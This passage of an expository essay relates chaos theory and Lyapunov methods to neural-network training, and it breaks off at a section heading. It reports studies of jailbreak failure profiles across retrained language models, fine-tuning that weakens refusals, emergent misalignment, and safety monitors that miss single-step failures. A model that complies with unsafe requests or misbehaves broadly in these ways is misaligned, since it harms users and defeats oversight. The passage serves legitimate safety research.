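# Predictable properties of learning systems with unpredictable trajectories

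## Chaos, averages and how a neural network is trained

The present state of a deterministic system fixes its entire future. Some deterministic systems are also chaotic, which means that two copies that start almost alike soon behave quite differently. A forecaster who knows the rules perfectly but the starting state only approximately can therefore predict such a system only for a limited time. Turbulent fluids and the atmosphere behave this way. The training of a neural network, the type of program behind current artificial intelligence, also does to a degree. Developers choose the data and settings for a training run, but they cannot predict the exact numbers in the finished network or how it will answer each question.

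A *coarse property* is a quantity that many different detailed states share. For example, countless arrangements of molecules give a gas the same temperature. The share of requests that a language model refuses is also a coarse property. Such properties can often be predicted because they can be regular even when the details are not. The standard example uses only three equations.

### Lorenz's three equations

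The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, described a layer of fluid, warm at the bottom and cool at the top, with three numbers that change over time:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

Here x is the intensity of the circulation, y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking currents, and z is how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. The left-hand sides are rates of change, so the equations give the direction and speed of motion from any state (x, y, z). The sequence of states the system passes through is its *trajectory*. Lorenz set the three constants to σ = 10, β = 8/3 and ρ = 28. The constant ρ represents the strength of the heating, and steady circulation becomes unstable when ρ exceeds about 24.74.

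Lorenz began the computation next to the state of no motion, at (0, 1, 0), and advanced it in steps of 0.01 time units. The state soon came close to one of two points of steady circulation, both at z = 27. Its oscillations around that point grew slowly until about step 1,650, when the state crossed to the other point, circled it once and came back. After that, it switched between the two at irregular intervals. Trajectories from other starting points soon reached the same thin, two-lobed set of states, which mathematicians call an *attractor*.

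Lorenz also noticed that the peak value of z on one circuit almost determines the next peak. In an idealised version of that relation, an error in one peak doubles at the next, so after k circuits it is 2ᵏ times as large. The *Lyapunov exponent*, usually written λ, is the average rate of this separation. (Strictly, a system has one exponent for each dimension, and the largest is the one that matters for forecasting.) If two trajectories start a tiny distance d₀ apart, then after time t their distance is roughly

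d(t) ≈ d₀ e^(λt)

for as long as it remains small. A computation in *Structural Distinction in ODE and PDE Chaos* (2026) tracks two neighbouring trajectories, rescales their separation at every step, and averages the logarithm of the growth. The result is 0.906 ± 0.001 per time unit. An error therefore grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 1.1 time units, a period that specialists call the Lyapunov time. Lorenz's doubling picture comes close to this: a circuit takes about 0.7 time units, and one doubling per circuit would mean an exponent of about 1.

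The exponent gives a forecast horizon. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of size Δ, the forecast lasts until

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/d₀).

With an initial error of one millionth and a tolerance of one, on an attractor about 40 units wide, the forecast horizon is 13.8/0.906, or about 15 time units (some twenty circuits). An instrument a thousand times more precise extends the horizon by ln(1000)/0.906, or about 7.6 time units, and the next thousandfold improvement adds only another 7.6.

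Computers run into the same limit because they store numbers with finitely many digits. The blog post *How chaotic is chaos?* shows that changing σ from 10 to 10.000000000000001 puts the computed solution on a different path by about t = 45, and that a correct trajectory up to t = 60 requires an accuracy of about 10⁻³² at each step. Its conclusion that forecasts of chaotic systems are "simply not possible" is too strong. In *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data*, Schötz and Boers (2025) fitted polynomials to error-free data from the Lorenz system. Their forecasts stayed close to a reference solution for 36 Lyapunov times with ordinary 64-bit data, and for 105 with 512-bit data. The reference was itself a numerical solution, so this agreement between two computations is little evidence of how well an observer could forecast a real fluid. Still,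 it shows that the forecast horizon grows with the logarithm of the precision, although no real thermometer could provide the precision these forecasts need.

### Averages on the same attractor

Long-run averages are far less sensitive to the starting state than individual trajectories are. In *Bounding averages rigorously using semidefinite programming*, Goluskin (2016) followed one chaotic trajectory for ten million time units, more than 13 million circuits, and obtained a mean z of about 23.55. Where the attractor is ergodic (roughly, where a single trajectory visits every part of it in the right proportions), every chaotic trajectory has the same mean, so an error in even the first digit of the starting state does not change it.

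Some starting states give a different mean z. A state exactly on a point of steady circulation stays there and has a mean of 27, a state at the origin has a mean of 0, and the unstable periodic orbits give other values. But these states, together with all those that converge to them, fill no volume, so a starting state chosen at random has zero probability of being one of them.

Averages over a finite number of readings also have predictable errors. *Rapid mixing for the Lorenz attractor and statistical limit laws* (2013) builds on earlier proofs that the classical Lorenz attractor has a single set of long-run statistics, and adds a central limit theorem for readings taken one time unit apart. The typical error of an average therefore shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so a hundred times more data makes the average ten times more accurate. Extra data improves forecasts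 of the state much less.

Some facts about averages need no simulation at all. Since z stays within bounds, its rate of change must average to zero over a long time, and the third equation then gives

mean(xy) = β × mean(z).

The same argument applied to x² gives mean(x²) = mean(xy). Both relations hold on every trajectory, chaotic or not, and with a mean z of 23.55 they give a mean x² of about 62.8. Goluskin uses a systematic version of this argument to find bounds on averages that hold for every trajectory. For example, the mean of z cannot exceed 27, as Malkus had already proved.

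A forecaster can also predict how the averages respond when the equations change. According to *Simplified Least Squares Shadowing sensitivity analysis for chaotic ODEs and PDEs* (2016), mean z rises by about 1 for each unit increase in ρ over a wide range. If the heating increases from ρ = 28 to ρ = 30, mean z should therefore be roughly 25.5, a prediction that doesn't require computing a new trajectory. *Singular hyperbolic attractors are statistical stable* (2020) proves that the long-run statistics vary continuously with the equations for a class of attractors that includes Lorenz's. Continuity rules out a sudden jump within the class, but it doesn't give a rate, and a large enough change in ρ can take the system out of the class. Even then the average may remain orderly. In *Least Squares Shadowing sensitivity analysis of chaotic limit cycle oscillations* (2012), the system changes character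 several times as ρ rises from 0 to 100, but mean z still appears to increase.

### Weather and climate

Lorenz (1975) drew the corresponding distinction for the atmosphere in *Climatic Predictability*. Weather is the complete state of the atmosphere at one instant, and climate is a set of statistics over many states, in practice those of a long but finite span of time. In the atmospheric models of the time, small errors doubled every two to four days, and motions too small for the models to resolve kept adding new errors. Lorenz therefore put the absolute limit for day-to-day weather forecasts at a few weeks.

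That limit does not settle what one can say about climate, and here Lorenz separated two kinds of prediction. A climatic prediction of the first kind says how the statistics will change as time passes, for instance whether next winter will be colder than normal. A prediction of the second kind says how the statistics would differ under other conditions, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air. It is conditional, since it does not include a forecast that the carbon dioxide will in fact double. (Usage has since shifted somewhat: the chapter *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability* applies "first kind" to any problem of forecasting from initial conditions, with the Lorenz model as its illustration.)

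Lorenz called a system transitive if it has a single stable set of long-run statistics. Other systems have two or more sets, and chance may decide which one prevails. An intermediate kind keeps one set of statistics for a very long time and then changes to another, as the Earth may do when it moves between ice ages and warmer periods. Someone who had sampled only one regime of such a system, in meteorology or any other field, could measure its averages precisely and still be badly wrong about the next regime. Lorenz did not know which of these descriptions fitted the Earth.

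### How a neural network is trained

A *neural network* is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. An input, such as an image or a passage of text, enters as a list of numbers. The network multiplies these by weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this through many layers to produce an output. In a language model, the output is a set of probabilities for the next word or word fragment. Large models have many billions of weights, which are not set by hand.

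Training sets them by repeated correction. The *loss* is a single number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are, and training is a search for weights that make it small. The usual method is *gradient descent*. For every weight, the computer works out how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the computer moves all the weights a small step the opposite way and starts again:

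new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The *learning rate* η sets the size of each step. In practice, each step uses only a small random batch of the training data, a method called *stochastic gradient descent*.

Suppose a network has one weight w and its loss is (w − 3)². The slope is 2(w − 3). Starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, the first two steps take w to 0.6 and then 1.08, while the loss falls from 9 to 5.76 and then to about 3.69. *Gradient flow* is the idealised version of this procedure with infinitely small steps, so the weights change continuously. Mathematicians like it because the tools of calculus apply to it directly. But actual training takes finite steps, and the two differ slightly even in this small example, where gradient flow would bring w to 0.99 instead of 1.08 over the same stretch of training.

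Training also involves chance, because the starting weights and the order of the training data are random. A computer generates these random choices from a single starting number, the *seed*, so reusing the seed reproduces them. The *training recipe* is everything the developers choose deliberately: the data, the architecture (the layout of the network), the optimiser (the exact rule for updating the weights) and settings such as the learning rate.

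Training a neural network is a dynamical system much like Lorenz's, but with billions of coordinates instead of three and discrete steps instead of continuous time. Its trajectory is the sequence of weight settings produced by the update rule. Lyapunov exponents can be defined for this system too. In *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD*, Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf (2022) found that the trajectories of small networks with slightly different starting weights separate exponentially early in training and more slowly later.

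Unlike a training run, a Lorenz trajectory can run forever on one attractor, which makes its averages independent of its starting point. Training is a single descent that stops, so theorems about infinite averages do not automatically cover it. The closest counterpart of climate in training is often the spread of results over many seeds under one recipe. Experiments must determine whether a given recipe has one such climate or several.

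### What counts as predictable

A property of a run is *predictable* if someone can state it before the run, from named information, and with a known error. The definition is strict because almost any outcome looks predictable to people who already know it. Requiring the statement before the run excludes curves fitted to the results afterwards. The information must be named because a forecast from the recipe alone is more useful than one that first requires a hundred smaller runs. The error must be known because otherwise "the loss will fall" would count as a forecast, although it is nearly always true and rarely helps anyone.

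The mean of z in Lorenz's system passes this test because it follows from three constants, and the error in estimating it shrinks at a known rate as the averaging time grows. The value of x at t = 100 fails, at least for anyone who knows the starting state only to 64-bit precision.

A coarse property can be predictable in four ways, even when the trajectory is not. It may keep its starting value throughout the trajectory, as the total energy does in a machine without friction. It may only move in one direction, or stay inside a region that no trajectory leaves, as the state of Lorenz's fluid eventually does. Its fluctuations may cancel out over a long time or over many parts. Or it may differ from one run to the next while its distribution over runs changes smoothly with the recipe, so a forecaster can give the odds without knowing any particular run's result.

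## Repeating the same training run

The most direct way to learn what a training recipe determines is to run it several times and compare the results. Researchers have done this with image classifiers, language models and, since October 2026, language models trained to refuse harmful requests. The runs usually end with very different weights but similar average scores, and they agree much less on individual inputs. This matters for safety because testers tend to examine one trained network and draw conclusions about the recipe.

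### Changing a single weight

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how much a tiny disturbance affects training when everything else stays the same. They trained a small image classifier, ResNet-20, to sort pictures into ten categories. At a chosen point they copied the network and added a little noise to the weights of one copy. Both copies then trained on the same data in the same order, with software that performed every calculation identically. Copies without added noise finished exactly alike, so any difference at the end came from the noise.

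The distance between the final weights is a poor guide to how different two networks are, because distant weights can compute nearly the same thing. The main measure was therefore the *loss barrier*. Take the final weights of the two copies, θ and θ′, and blend them in proportions α and 1 − α. The barrier is the most by which the loss L of a blended network exceeds the same blend of the two original losses:

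barrier = max over α of [L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)]

Suppose both copies have a loss of 0.13 and the network made by averaging their weights has a loss of 1.13. The barrier is then at least 1, and some networks between the two copies perform much worse than either copy. If there is no barrier, the copies lie in the same valley of the loss, and their average also works.

The effect of a disturbance depended heavily on its timing. At the very start of training, noise amounting to 0.01% of the size of the initial weights reliably produced a large barrier. Changing just one weight still produced a barrier, even though a change that small is well below the noise that ordinary computing hardware introduces. Once training was 0.5% complete, the same disturbances had much less effect. Halfway through, only much larger noise, about a tenth of the size of the initial weights, produced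 a barrier.

One step of gradient descent multiplies a small difference in a weight between two runs by roughly (1 − ηh), where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss in that direction. In the earlier example with the loss (w − 3)², h is 2 and η is 0.1, so each step shrinks the difference to 0.8 of its size. The difference grows where the loss curves downwards, because h is negative there, and where the loss curves upwards so strongly that steps overshoot the minimum and land farther from it. At the start of training, noise in random directions caused large barriers just as noise along a gradient did, so Kwok and colleagues attribute the early sensitivity to the state of the network rather than the direction of the noise. Plausibly, a new network can still reach many valleys, while a partly trained one has settled into one of them. Raising the learning rate more slowly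 at the start made training less sensitive, as did using a wider and shallower network, but even the two together did not remove the effect.

Under every training setting, the disturbed networks classified 88–90% of the test images correctly, and the height of the barrier showed no relation to accuracy. Reordering the neurons in a layer leaves a network's output unchanged, so the researchers tested whether the copies differed only in the order of their neurons. They searched for a reordering that would align the copies, but the one they found did not lower the barriers. Their search method is approximate and could have missed a better match. However, the copies also responded differently to the same images in their last internal layers, which reordering alone would not cause.

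The butterfly in the title comes from chaos theory, but training resembles Lorenz's equations only loosely. In ResNet-20, neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially, and the curves for large and small disturbances were almost indistinguishable. A smaller disturbance seems to have hardly delayed the separation, whereas in Lorenz's system a smaller error keeps the forecast accurate for longer.

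Other networks behave more like Lorenz's system. Herrmann and colleagues saw exponential separation early in training. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2026) describes a network of about 50,000 weights that learns to read handwritten digits. It converged smoothly at low learning rates, but at higher ones disturbances of one hundred-millionth grew exponentially for a while, giving a positive Lyapunov exponent. This happened from nearly every starting point above a learning rate of about 7.5, which was also the rate at which the network reached 90% accuracy soonest. Whether training is strictly chaotic therefore depends on the settings and the stretch of training, so it is safer to call it "sensitive to its starting state".

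Networks that have already been trained are much less sensitive to disturbances when training continues. When Kwok and colleagues took a larger image classifier trained on one set of pictures and continued its training on another, disturbances of 0.001% and 1% each left the copies' weights about 40 units apart, with no measurable barrier between them. Language models were less consistent, and for some tasks a longer first stage of training made the later stage more sensitive to disturbances. Safety training is a later stage of this kind, so its stability needs to be measured separately.

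### Ten seeds of one language model

In practice, repeated runs differ in their random seeds rather than by a deliberate change to one weight. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten such runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Every run used the same text collection and lasted 143,000 steps.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was generally steady from seed to seed. Agreement on individual answers was only moderate. The researchers measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

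κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two sets of science questions, κ settled at about 0.5. If two models choose each of four options equally often, they would agree 25% of the time by chance, and a κ of 0.5 means that they give the same answer 62.5% of the time. κ had been higher, about 0.7, near step 1,000, when the models were much less accurate. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were then defaulting to the same wrong answers.

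*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) followed this process in more detail, using five of the ten seeds. For each word in a test passage, it compared the probabilities that two models assigned to every possible next word. Between steps 16 and 256 the models grew more alike, because all of them were learning how common each word is regardless of context. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they began to use context, each in its own way, and their predictions moved apart. After that they slowly converged again, with larger models converging faster. The smallest models finished about as far apart as they had started. Predictions for common words and for grammatical words such as "the" agreed well by the end of training, but for rare words the trained models disagreed more than untrained ones had. The loss fell steadily throughout,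 even while the models moved apart.

Average accuracy can hold steady even when runs disagree on many examples, because the differences cancel. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) distinguishes a network's score on a particular test set from its true error rate, which is the rate over all the examples the test might have contained. After full-length training, the true error rate had a standard deviation between runs of only 0.033 percentage points. Test-set scores had about 20 times the variance of the true error rate. One run does better on some examples and another on others, almost independently, so most of the difference in scores comes from which examples happen to be in the test. Fluctuations across many parts cancel in the same way in a gas, which makes its temperature predictable. In networks, this cancelling takes time to develop during training,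 and runs that stopped early may have differed more in their true error rates.

Cancellation also fails when a whole run goes wrong. Two of the ten PolyPythias runs with 410 million weights had sudden spikes in their loss and ended with clearly worse accuracy. None of the 40 smaller runs did. Ten runs are too few to show how common such failures are, since two in ten is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 3% and 56%. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports a worse case, in which eight runs of a language model differed only in starting weights and data order. Five ended with a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Perplexity is another form of the loss, roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing among. The mean of all eight runs would describe neither the good runs nor the bad ones, and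 the same problem arises with skills that some seeds learn and others do not.

Van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict which runs would fail. They fitted a statistical model that assigns each saved version of a network to one of five states, based on summary figures such as the overall size of its weights. The two failing runs left the usual sequence of states long before their accuracy dropped. But reliably predicting the final accuracy required data from about 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, or 84% of the run.

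### 150 models with the same safety training

The base models in PolyPythias had no safety training. Commercial language models usually go through *pretraining*, in which the network learns to predict a huge body of text, and then *post-training*, a much shorter stage in which developers teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) examines how repeating pretraining affects refusals. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training.

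One study started with 75 models from a public collection, each with one billion weights. They covered 25 data recipes, which are different ways of choosing and filtering the training text, with three pretraining seeds per recipe. Each model went through the same safety post-training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. Each of these answered the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and an automatic classifier labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A model's profile is the list of how often it failed to refuse each prompt.

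The design borrows from twin studies in genetics, treating two models from the same pretraining run as identical twins. If twins resemble each other much more than two models that share only a data recipe, the pretraining run must account for the difference. The researchers measured resemblance by the correlation between profiles, which is 1 when two models' failure rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, so the measured correlation would fall short of 1 even for two identical models. The researchers therefore estimated each profile's reliability by comparing the model's odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones, and corrected the correlation accordingly. For one recipe, this raised the correlation between twins from 0.930 to about 0.985.

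| What two models share besides safety training | Correlation of profiles | Failures on the first model's worst prompts, relative to the first model | First model's near-certain failures that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.994 | 75.0% |
| Only the data recipe | 0.811 | 0.931 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.919 | 58.7% |

A new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the data lowers it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. For one recipe, the team also tested models with 150 million and 300 million weights, and the gap between twins and same-recipe pairs was slightly larger (0.204 and 0.211).

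The automatic classifier is a weak point because it often missed refusals. The average failure rate was 52.8% by its labels but 27.8% after an audit. Two of the researchers also labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, without knowing which model wrote each one. In these labels, twins were still more alike than same-recipe pairs, by 0.156 before correcting for noise, but the margin of error was wide (0.036 to 0.294). The gap is therefore probably real, although the absolute failure rates are much less certain.

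### How often a model fails, and on which inputs

Two models can each fail on 30% of prompts without failing on the same ones, so Chang and colleagues analysed the average failure rate separately. They attribute 49% of its variance across the 150 models to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run within a recipe, and 19% to the post-training seed. These estimates are very uncertain. The data recipe's share could lie between 12% and 70%, and the pretraining run's between 16% and 59%. Still, the choice of data appears to matter a good deal for how often a model fails, while adding little to explaining which prompts it fails on.

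Retrained models share most of their failure pattern, although the paper's title suggests that their weaknesses are quite different. A correlation of 0.811 means that one model's profile accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the other's (0.811² ≈ 0.66). The table's third column also shows this overlap. The researchers took the tenth of prompts on which one model failed most often and gave them to a second model from another run of the same recipe, which failed on them only about 7% less often than the first. The last column shows less overlap, since about 39% of near-certain failures did not recur, but it counts only prompts on which a model fails at least nine times in ten. A prompt that slips from 95% to 85% therefore drops out of the count, and even between twins, a quarter of the near-certain failures drop out.

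Much of the shared pattern reflects the prompts more than the models, because some prompts are harder than others for any model with this safety training to resist. On a subset of prompts with recurring parts, the researchers estimated how effective each part was against each model and subtracted that effect. The gap between twins and same-recipe pairs then rose from 0.210 to 0.525. The remainder is a model's reaction to particular combinations of parts, which depends heavily on the pretraining run. This reaction is distinctive enough that, given a model's profile, the researchers could pick out its twin's pretraining run from all 75 every time. Fifty randomly chosen prompts were enough in 98% of attempts.

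So a retrained model will have largely the same weak areas but different specific weak points. Knowing the shared weak areas may be enough for a developer who wants to estimate roughly how much protection a training recipe offers. But a developer who has found and fixed a list of individual failures in one model can't rely on that list being complete for the next.

### Running the same seed again

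Repeating a training run with the same seed can produce a different model. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their models twice more from its original seed, with identical starting weights and the same order of data. After the same safety training, the profiles of the original and the two reruns had an average correlation of 0.844, slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds of this recipe and far below the 0.985 for twins.

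Training runs with the same seed can differ because graphics processors split a long sum among many small units, and the order in which the partial results arrive can vary. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total. In a separate test, three runs from one seed already differed after the first step, by a few millionths of the size of the weights. By step 100 the difference had grown about 7,600-fold, to 2% of their size. A full-length rerun finished 94% as far from the original as a run with a different seed would have been, but its loss on unseen text stayed within about 0.01 of the original runs' average for almost all of training.

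The team also trained models that shared only their starting weights or only their data order, both of which the seed determines. These models were no more alike than models that shared neither. Under the earlier definition, a forecast has to name the information it uses. The seed is almost useless for predicting the details of a model's refusals, at least on hardware that does not repeat its calculations exactly. The finished pretrained network is far more useful, but it exists only after most of the training is done.

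### Changes after pretraining

Many users adapt a finished model by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a small dataset. This can weaken a model's refusals even if the new data are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models on two general question-and-answer datasets, with five seeds for each combination. They then measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, that share was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Some of the difference arose because the models chose the words of their answers partly by chance.

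The direction of the change was more predictable than its size. Fine-tuning substantially increased the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled in every combination of open model and dataset. But OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards of its own. If so, a forecast based on the open models would have been wrong because it left out safeguards that outsiders could not see.

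The end of pretraining can matter as well. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes branches of a single pretraining run that received different text for the final 500 million words or word fragments, about 1% of the total, and then identical post-training. Chang and colleagues report that the branches refused at similar rates after the first part of post-training but at different rates after the second, because some lost less of the habit of refusing than others. A test between the two parts would have missed this difference.

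A model's answers can vary even when its training does not. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four unchanged models on the same 876 harmful requests under 20 settings, which varied the random seed for the answers and the amount of randomness in word choice. For 18–28% of the requests, depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once between refusal, partial help and full compliance. Researchers who compare two training runs using one answer per prompt would mistake some of this variation for a difference between the runs. This is why it matters that the 150-model study used 20 answers per prompt and corrected for noise.

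### From one tested model to a retrained one

In the study by Chang and colleagues, a single model's failure rate typically lay 3.44 percentage points from the average for its data recipe. If two models from the same recipe vary independently, the typical difference between them is √2 times as large, or about 4.9 points. A tester who measured a rate of 50% on one model could then expect a retrained one to lie between roughly 40% and 60%. This meets the definition of a predictable property, but only because someone had trained enough models to measure the error, which can't be estimated from one model alone.

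An error of this size matters for some decisions but not others. The average failure rates of the 25 data recipes had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, so comparing two recipes using one model each put them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time. Three pretraining runs per recipe would cut the typical error to 1.99 points.

The forecast for a particular prompt depends on how extreme the prompt is. Whatever their pretraining run, the models tended to refuse the plainest harmful requests and fail on the strongest jailbreaks, so most of the uncertainty is presumably about prompts in between. The forecast also depends on which training stages the developer repeats. If the developer repeats only post-training, with the same data and settings, nearly all of the old test results should still hold. After a new pretraining run, the developer needs to search for specific failures again, even if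 the recipe and seed are the same.

Nobody has yet done this experiment on a model of the size that companies now sell. Fehlauer and colleagues found that, among models of 14 million to 410 million weights, larger ones tended to reconverge, which suggests that retrained large models might share more of their failures. The gap between twins and same-recipe pairs was also smaller at one billion weights than at 300 million, but three sizes and one recipe are weak evidence about larger models. The main obstacle is the computing required. Another group pretrained a model with seven billion weights ten times, and each run took about 15,000 processor-hours.

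Even in cheaper fine-tuning experiments, one run per condition is still common. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow dataset makes a model misbehave more broadly. It covers eight models and thirteen datasets, with one fine-tuning seed for each of the 104 combinations, and lists the use of a single seed as a limitation. Its margins of error account for the choice of test questions but not the full variation between training runs, so a small difference between two of its models could disappear if someone trained them again.

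## Proving that a system stays within safe limits with Lyapunov functions

Repeated training runs show how much results vary, but only for recipes that someone can afford to repeat. For some systems, a proof can establish limits on every trajectory without any runs and without solving the equations of motion. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the method in 1892, and the Lyapunov exponent used for chaotic systems is also named after him.

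### A pendulum that cannot go over the top

A *Lyapunov function* is a quantity V, computed from the state of a system, that never rises along any trajectory. If the state x changes at the rate dx/dt = f(x), the chain rule gives

dV/dt = ∇V(x) · f(x),

where ∇V is the list of slopes of V. The right-hand side depends only on the present state, so a mathematician can check its sign state by state without following a single trajectory. If it is never positive, a trajectory that starts with V at or below some level c can't reach a state where V is higher. The states with V ≤ c then form an *invariant region*, which trajectories may enter but never leave.

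Take a pendulum with friction. Let θ be its angle in radians from hanging straight down and ω its speed of rotation. In suitable units,

dθ/dt = ω

dω/dt = −sin θ − bω

where b is the strength of the friction. The course exercise *Discussion 2 Lyapunov Stability Solns* uses the pendulum's energy as the Lyapunov function:

V = ½ω² + (1 − cos θ)

The rate of change of V = ω²/2 + 1 − cos θ is ω(−sin θ − bω) + ω sin θ = −bω², which is never positive, so V never increases. At the starting angle of 1 and speed of 1, V is 0.5 + 0.46, or about 0.96. When the pendulum points straight up, 1 − cos θ equals 2, so V would have to be at least 2 for the pendulum to go over the top. It never reaches the horizontal either, because 1 − cos θ can't exceed 0.96, which keeps the angle below about 1.53 radians, or 88 degrees.

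The proof depends only on the sign of b, so the limit is the same for light, heavy, or time-varying friction, although each gives a different trajectory. A motor that pushed the pendulum would invalidate the proof, because it could make V rise.

Control engineers usually want to show that a system settles down as well as stays within limits. They look for a V that is zero at the desired resting state, positive everywhere else, and strictly falling until the system gets there. Every trajectory that starts in an invariant region with such a V ends at the resting state. The full set of starting states from which this happens is the *region of attraction*, or *basin of attraction*. The pendulum needs a further argument, because its energy momentarily stops falling whenever it changes direction. The course text *Underactuated Robotics* notes that the energy almost always decreases, so the pendulum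 eventually comes to rest.

A Lyapunov function can prove that even a chaotic system stays within limits. For Lorenz's equations, the quantity ρx² + σy² + σ(z − 2ρ)² falls whenever the state lies outside a certain ellipsoid. Every trajectory therefore ends up in a bounded region around that ellipsoid, although nobody can predict far ahead where in the region it will be.

### Barrier certificates and random systems

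A system can be safe without ever settling down. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2007) describes a way to prove safety alone. A *barrier certificate* is a function B that is zero or negative at every permitted starting state, is positive at every unsafe state, and never rises along a trajectory. No trajectory can therefore go from a permitted starting state to an unsafe state. For the pendulum, B = V − 1 is a barrier certificate if the permitted starting states are those with V ≤ 1 and the unsafe states are those in which the pendulum points straight up.

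Wind or a slippery floor can make the value of a Lyapunov function rise occasionally. For random systems, the condition is therefore that its expected next value, given everything so far, is no higher than its present value. A random quantity with this property is called a *supermartingale*. If a supermartingale is never negative, starts at 0.01, and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, the chance that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most 1%.

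To see why, imagine a huge number of runs, and freeze each one at the moment it becomes unsafe. The average of M over all the runs can't exceed 0.01 at any later time, because freezing a run doesn't raise the average. M is at least 1 in every frozen run and never negative in the others, so at most 1% of the runs can be frozen. This bound holds however long the system runs. In general, the chance of ever becoming unsafe is at most the starting value of M divided by its lowest value in the unsafe states, as in *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (2025). The underlying result is Ville's inequality, which *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses to bound the chance that a system leaves its safe set within a given number of steps.

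Small violations of the condition can add up. If M can rise by 0.0001 per step on average, the bound after N steps becomes 0.01 + 0.0001N. This is 2% after 100 steps and reaches 100% after 9,900, at which point the bound is useless.

The proof also depends on the assumed probabilities. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that starts 10 units from its target. On flat ground, each step takes it 0.01 closer with probability 3/4 or makes it slip back 0.01 with probability 1/4. Its distance from the target falls by 0.005 per step on average, which proves that it will arrive if the ground is flat all the way. But if the ground slopes between distances 3 and 7, slips are more likely there. At the steepest setting in the example, a slip is certain at distance 5, so the robot never gets past that point.

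Giacobbe and colleagues therefore add a monitor that watches the real system. It places imaginary bets that the certificate's value will fall by less than it should. As long as the certificate's condition holds, the winnings can't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, an alarm set to go off at 100 times the initial stake then has at most a 1% chance of ever going off, however long the monitor runs. But the monitor needs time to collect evidence, so it offers little protection against a failure that happens in a single step.

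### The loss as a Lyapunov function

Training has an obvious candidate for V. Under gradient flow, the weights w follow dw/dt = −∇L(w), where L is the loss. The chain rule then gives

dL/dt = ∇L · dw/dt = −|∇L|² ≤ 0.

The loss never rises, so the weights can't leave the region where the loss is at or below its starting value. In the earlier example, where the loss is (w − 3)² and w starts at 0, w must stay between 0 and 6.

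Ordinary gradient descent has this property only if its steps are small enough. In the same example, each step with learning rate η multiplies the weight's distance from 3 by 1 − 2η. If η is 1.1, this factor is −1.2, and the first step raises the loss from 9 to 12.96. A step computed on a random batch can also raise the overall loss while lowering the loss on that batch, and in practice the loss often fluctuates as it declines.

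Even where the proof holds, it sets a loose limit. A classifier that gives ten categories equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. If training starts there, the proof guarantees only that the loss will not end up above 2.3.

The proof also doesn't determine which minimum the weights will reach. The loss (w² − 1)² has minima at w = 1 and w = −1. Gradient flow reaches w = 1 if it starts from w = 0.1, and w = −1 if it starts from w = −0.1. The loss takes the same values over time in both cases, falling from 0.98 to 0, so it can't be used to predict which minimum the weights will reach. Large networks have far more possible endpoints, and the copies that Kwok and colleagues disturbed early in training reached different valleys with similar accuracy.

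We can also infer little about rare behaviour from a low loss, because the loss is an average. The average can be 0.1 even if the loss is 10 on one training example in a hundred, where the network would give the right answer a probability of about 0.00005. The proof sets no limit for inputs outside the training data. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, reruns from one seed had nearly the same loss on unseen text but noticeably different patterns of refusal.

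To use the loss as a safety certificate, someone would have to show that every unsafe setting of the weights has a higher loss than any setting that training can reach. There is little reason to expect this, because a language model that fluently continues a dangerous set of instructions may have a very low loss if its training text contains similar passages.

### Certificates for neural-network controllers

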